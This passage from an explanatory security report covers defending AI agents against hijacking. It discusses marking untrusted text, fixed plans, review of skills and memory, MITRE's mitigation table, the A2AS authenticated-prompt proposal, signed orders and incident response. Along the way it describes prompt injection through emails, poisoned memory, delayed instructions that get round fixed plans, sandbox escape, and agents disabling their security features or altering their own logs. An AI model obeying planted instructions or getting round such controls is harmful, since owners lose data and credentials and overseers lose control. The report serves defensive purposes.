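| User confirmation | Asks a person before risky actions or changes to memory | Medium | Medium | Low |
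| Per-step tool limits | Allow only the tools the current step needs | Medium | High | Medium |
| Separating instructions from data | Processes the two in different ways, for instance with two models | High | High | Medium |
| Memory resetting | Regularly returns the system to a clean state | High | High | Low |

Marking untrusted text is the least disruptive defence, but it depends on the model following the markings. Separating instructions from data is among the most disruptive, and is the only defence in the table that Brodt and colleagues class as prevention.

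Fixing a plan in advance falls between these two. If the plan for the README task is to read a page and then edit one file, text on the page cannot add a search for passwords, but it can still influence what the agent writes in the file. Researchers have also got round this defence with instructions that take effect only in a later exchange, when the agent makes a new plan. Fixed plans suit routine jobs better than investigations, in which the agent has to change course as it learns more.

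### Reviewing skills, memory and instruction files

An attacker who wants lasting control through planted instructions needs the agent to read them again. Defenders can therefore treat anything the agent rereads like program code, recording each change and having a person review it. ASD's ACSC recommends a list of approved tools and versions, integrity checks on the agent's task definitions, and a way to return to a known-good state.

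Approval needs to cover a skill's version as well as its name, because its author can alter the skill after a company has approved it. Approval also offers little protection if the skill fetches its instructions from a website each time it runs, as the Moltbook skill did. A reviewer would need to reject such a skill or save a fixed copy of the instructions.

The simplest way to protect files that the owner writes is to make them read-only for the agent. Memory is harder to protect because the agent is supposed to add to it. One compromise is to ask the owner to approve each addition, but many are trivial, and the owner may start approving them without reading them. Regular resets avoid that problem but erase the preferences and project history that make memory useful.

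The agencies also advise organisations to prevent agents from changing their own privileges or writing to their own logs. These restrictions rarely interfere with ordinary tasks, but they are difficult to enforce when the agent runs under the owner's account, because that account can usually change the agent's privilege settings and log files.

### MITRE's list of mitigations

A table in MITRE's February 2026 OpenClaw investigation matches 14 attack techniques with defences. For prompt injection, it lists guardrails (automatic checks on a model's inputs and outputs) and restrictions on using tools in response to untrusted data. For poisoned memory, it lists six defences, including memory hardening, activity logging and splitting the agent into separate components. One weakness the investigation records in OpenClaw is that a single agent both read untrusted material and carried out powerful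 actions, using the same memory for both.

For three techniques, the table has only the words "Still Under Investigation":

- getting someone to open a malicious link
- escaping from a container or sandbox to the host computer
- changing the agent's configuration to disable its security features.

The one-click attack on OpenClaw combined all three techniques. OpenClaw had already fixed that flaw, and defenders have general measures against each technique, such as storing the configuration where the agent cannot change it. The blank entries mean MITRE had not yet settled on a mitigation to recommend.

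The table also has no row for command and control, although the same investigation describes HiddenLayer's demonstration of it. The defences listed for prompt injection and poisoned memory would help, because that attack depended on both. Brodt and colleagues similarly skip from persistence to lateral movement in their review of defences, although they mention that injection filters can also be applied to command and control. In both works, the main way to prevent this kind of control is to block the steps that lead to it.

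On 9 November, the US standards institute NIST (2026) published a draft classification of attacks on agentic systems and the corresponding mitigations. The draft may fill some of these gaps and is open for comment until 18 December.

### Can a prompt prove where it came from?

Language models receive orders and outside text in the same stream. Neelou, Novikov and colleagues (2025), in *A2AS*, propose attaching evidence of origin to each piece of text before the model processes it. They call the results authenticated prompts, and the process has three steps:

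1. When a message or tool result arrives, the agent program computes an integrity hash, a short code derived from the text, its origin and other details about the request.
2. The program wraps the text in tags that carry the code.
3. Before the model processes the text, the program checks the code. It can record the origin of text that passes, and reject text that fails.

If someone alters the text between the first step and the third, the code no longer matches. But a hash alone does not prove who wrote the text, because anyone who knows the method can compute a valid one. Proving origin requires a secret that an impostor lacks. Neelou and colleagues compare their method to HMAC, a standard way of signing requests with a secret key, but do not say who would hold the key.

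How well signing protects against unauthorised remote tasking depends on who holds the signing key. If the provider's relay signs every message from a signed-in account, a thief with a stolen login gets valid signatures too. If the key never leaves the owner's phone and the laptop checks the signatures, neither the thief nor the relay can forge an order. ASD's ACSC recommends signing authorised commands and checking that messages are recent as well as intact. Without the recency check, an attacker could record a genuine order and resend it later.

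There is little published evidence that A2AS works. Another of its components is a set of standing instructions that tell the model to distrust outside text. Neelou and colleagues state that these instructions significantly reduce the success rate of attacks, but they report no experiment or figures and leave benchmarking to future research. They acknowledge that models may interpret the instructions differently, that small models may not reason well enough to apply them, and that some attacks through images or other media could get past them. The added tags and instructions also give the model more text to process, which users pay for.

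Authentication does little against prompt injection, as the paper's own example shows. A user asks an assistant to summarise a week's emails, one of which contains an instruction to forward mail to an outsider. The user's request and the batch of emails each have an integrity hash, and the emails' hash would be valid because nobody altered them after the assistant fetched them. The assistant is safe in the example only because the model recognises the planted instruction and ignores it.

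A2AS also includes behaviour certificates, which list the actions an agent may take. Ordinary code outside the model enforces them, so an assistant with read-only access to a mailbox could not forward the emails even if it tried to follow the planted instruction. This form of reduced permissions works whether or not anyone has authenticated the prompt.

An order can be unsafe even with perfect proof of who sent it. In an example from ASD's ACSC, a malicious insider asks an agent to install a security update on every computer and to "clean up the firewall logs" at the same time. The agent does both because its permissions allow it, although the insider is not in the privileged IT group. Investigators could identify the sender from a signature, but to prevent the deletion, the agent program would have to check whether the sender had the authority to delete logs, or hold the request for someone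 else to review, as the agencies recommend.

If orders had to be signed, an owner who lost a phone would have to cancel its signing key and enrol a new one before sending further work. Chat apps that can't produce the signature could no longer direct the agent.

NIST has begun a series of articles on the wider problem of agent identity. *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026), published in August, argues for a strong identity foundation, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed in October. The NCSC recommends giving each agent its own identity. An organisation can then withdraw one agent's access without locking out the agent's owner, and can distinguish the agent's actions from the owner's in its logs.

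### After a suspected takeover

Official advice on incident response was written mainly for cases other than hijacked agents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents. The agencies define an incident as significant action that an agent takes without direction from its operator or an attacker, which excludes hijacking. Their general sequence still applies to a hijacked agent: preserving evidence, shutting down the activity, and verifying containment before letting the agent resume.

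For an agent on a laptop, the work could proceed as follows:

1. **Isolate the machine.** Disconnecting it from every network stops new orders, outgoing results and model requests all at once. A command that is already running may continue, so if it is destroying files, stop it immediately. Otherwise leave the machine switched on, because a shutdown erases evidence held in its working memory.
2. **Preserve the records.** Copy the agent's transcripts, settings and stored instructions, along with the endpoint security records, before cleaning anything. Ask the AI provider for its records of sign-ins and connected devices.
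3. **End the sessions.** From a different, trusted device, sign the AI account out everywhere and remove any paired phone or computer that the owner does not recognise. Close the agent program on the laptop too. Claude Code can reconnect to its remote session after a short network outage, so a brief isolation may only pause the channel.
4. **Revoke credentials.** Replace the AI account's password and tokens, then everything else the agent could reach. The NCSC's list includes API keys, SSH keys, signed-in sessions and OAuth grants, which are permissions for one service to act on another. Each replacement may break a script or connected app that used the old credential.
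5. **Remove stored instructions.** Check memory, instruction files, skills, add-ons, hooks and scheduled jobs, and restore them from a copy made before the takeover. If there may be an implant, reinstall the operating system, because cleaning up the agent will not remove it.
6. **Test before reconnecting fully.** Start the agent with few permissions and a restricted network, and watch for attempts to contact unfamiliar addresses or restore deleted instructions.

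The order of the steps should depend on the evidence. If a thief is using the owner's account, steps 3 and 4 are urgent, because the thief can use copied credentials on another computer even while the laptop is offline. One person can preserve records while another revokes access. If the agent followed planted text and the account is secure, more of the effort should go into step 5.

Isolation is easier if it is arranged beforehand. The NCSC advises organisations to keep an emergency shutdown so staff can quickly "pull the plug", according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*. Mascellino reports that this includes being able to cut the agent off from the network and its model. An employer can do this remotely through the software that manages its laptops, while someone with a personal computer may have to get home first. A current list of the agent's credentials also saves time, because without one the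 owner has to work out which keys to replace during the emergency.
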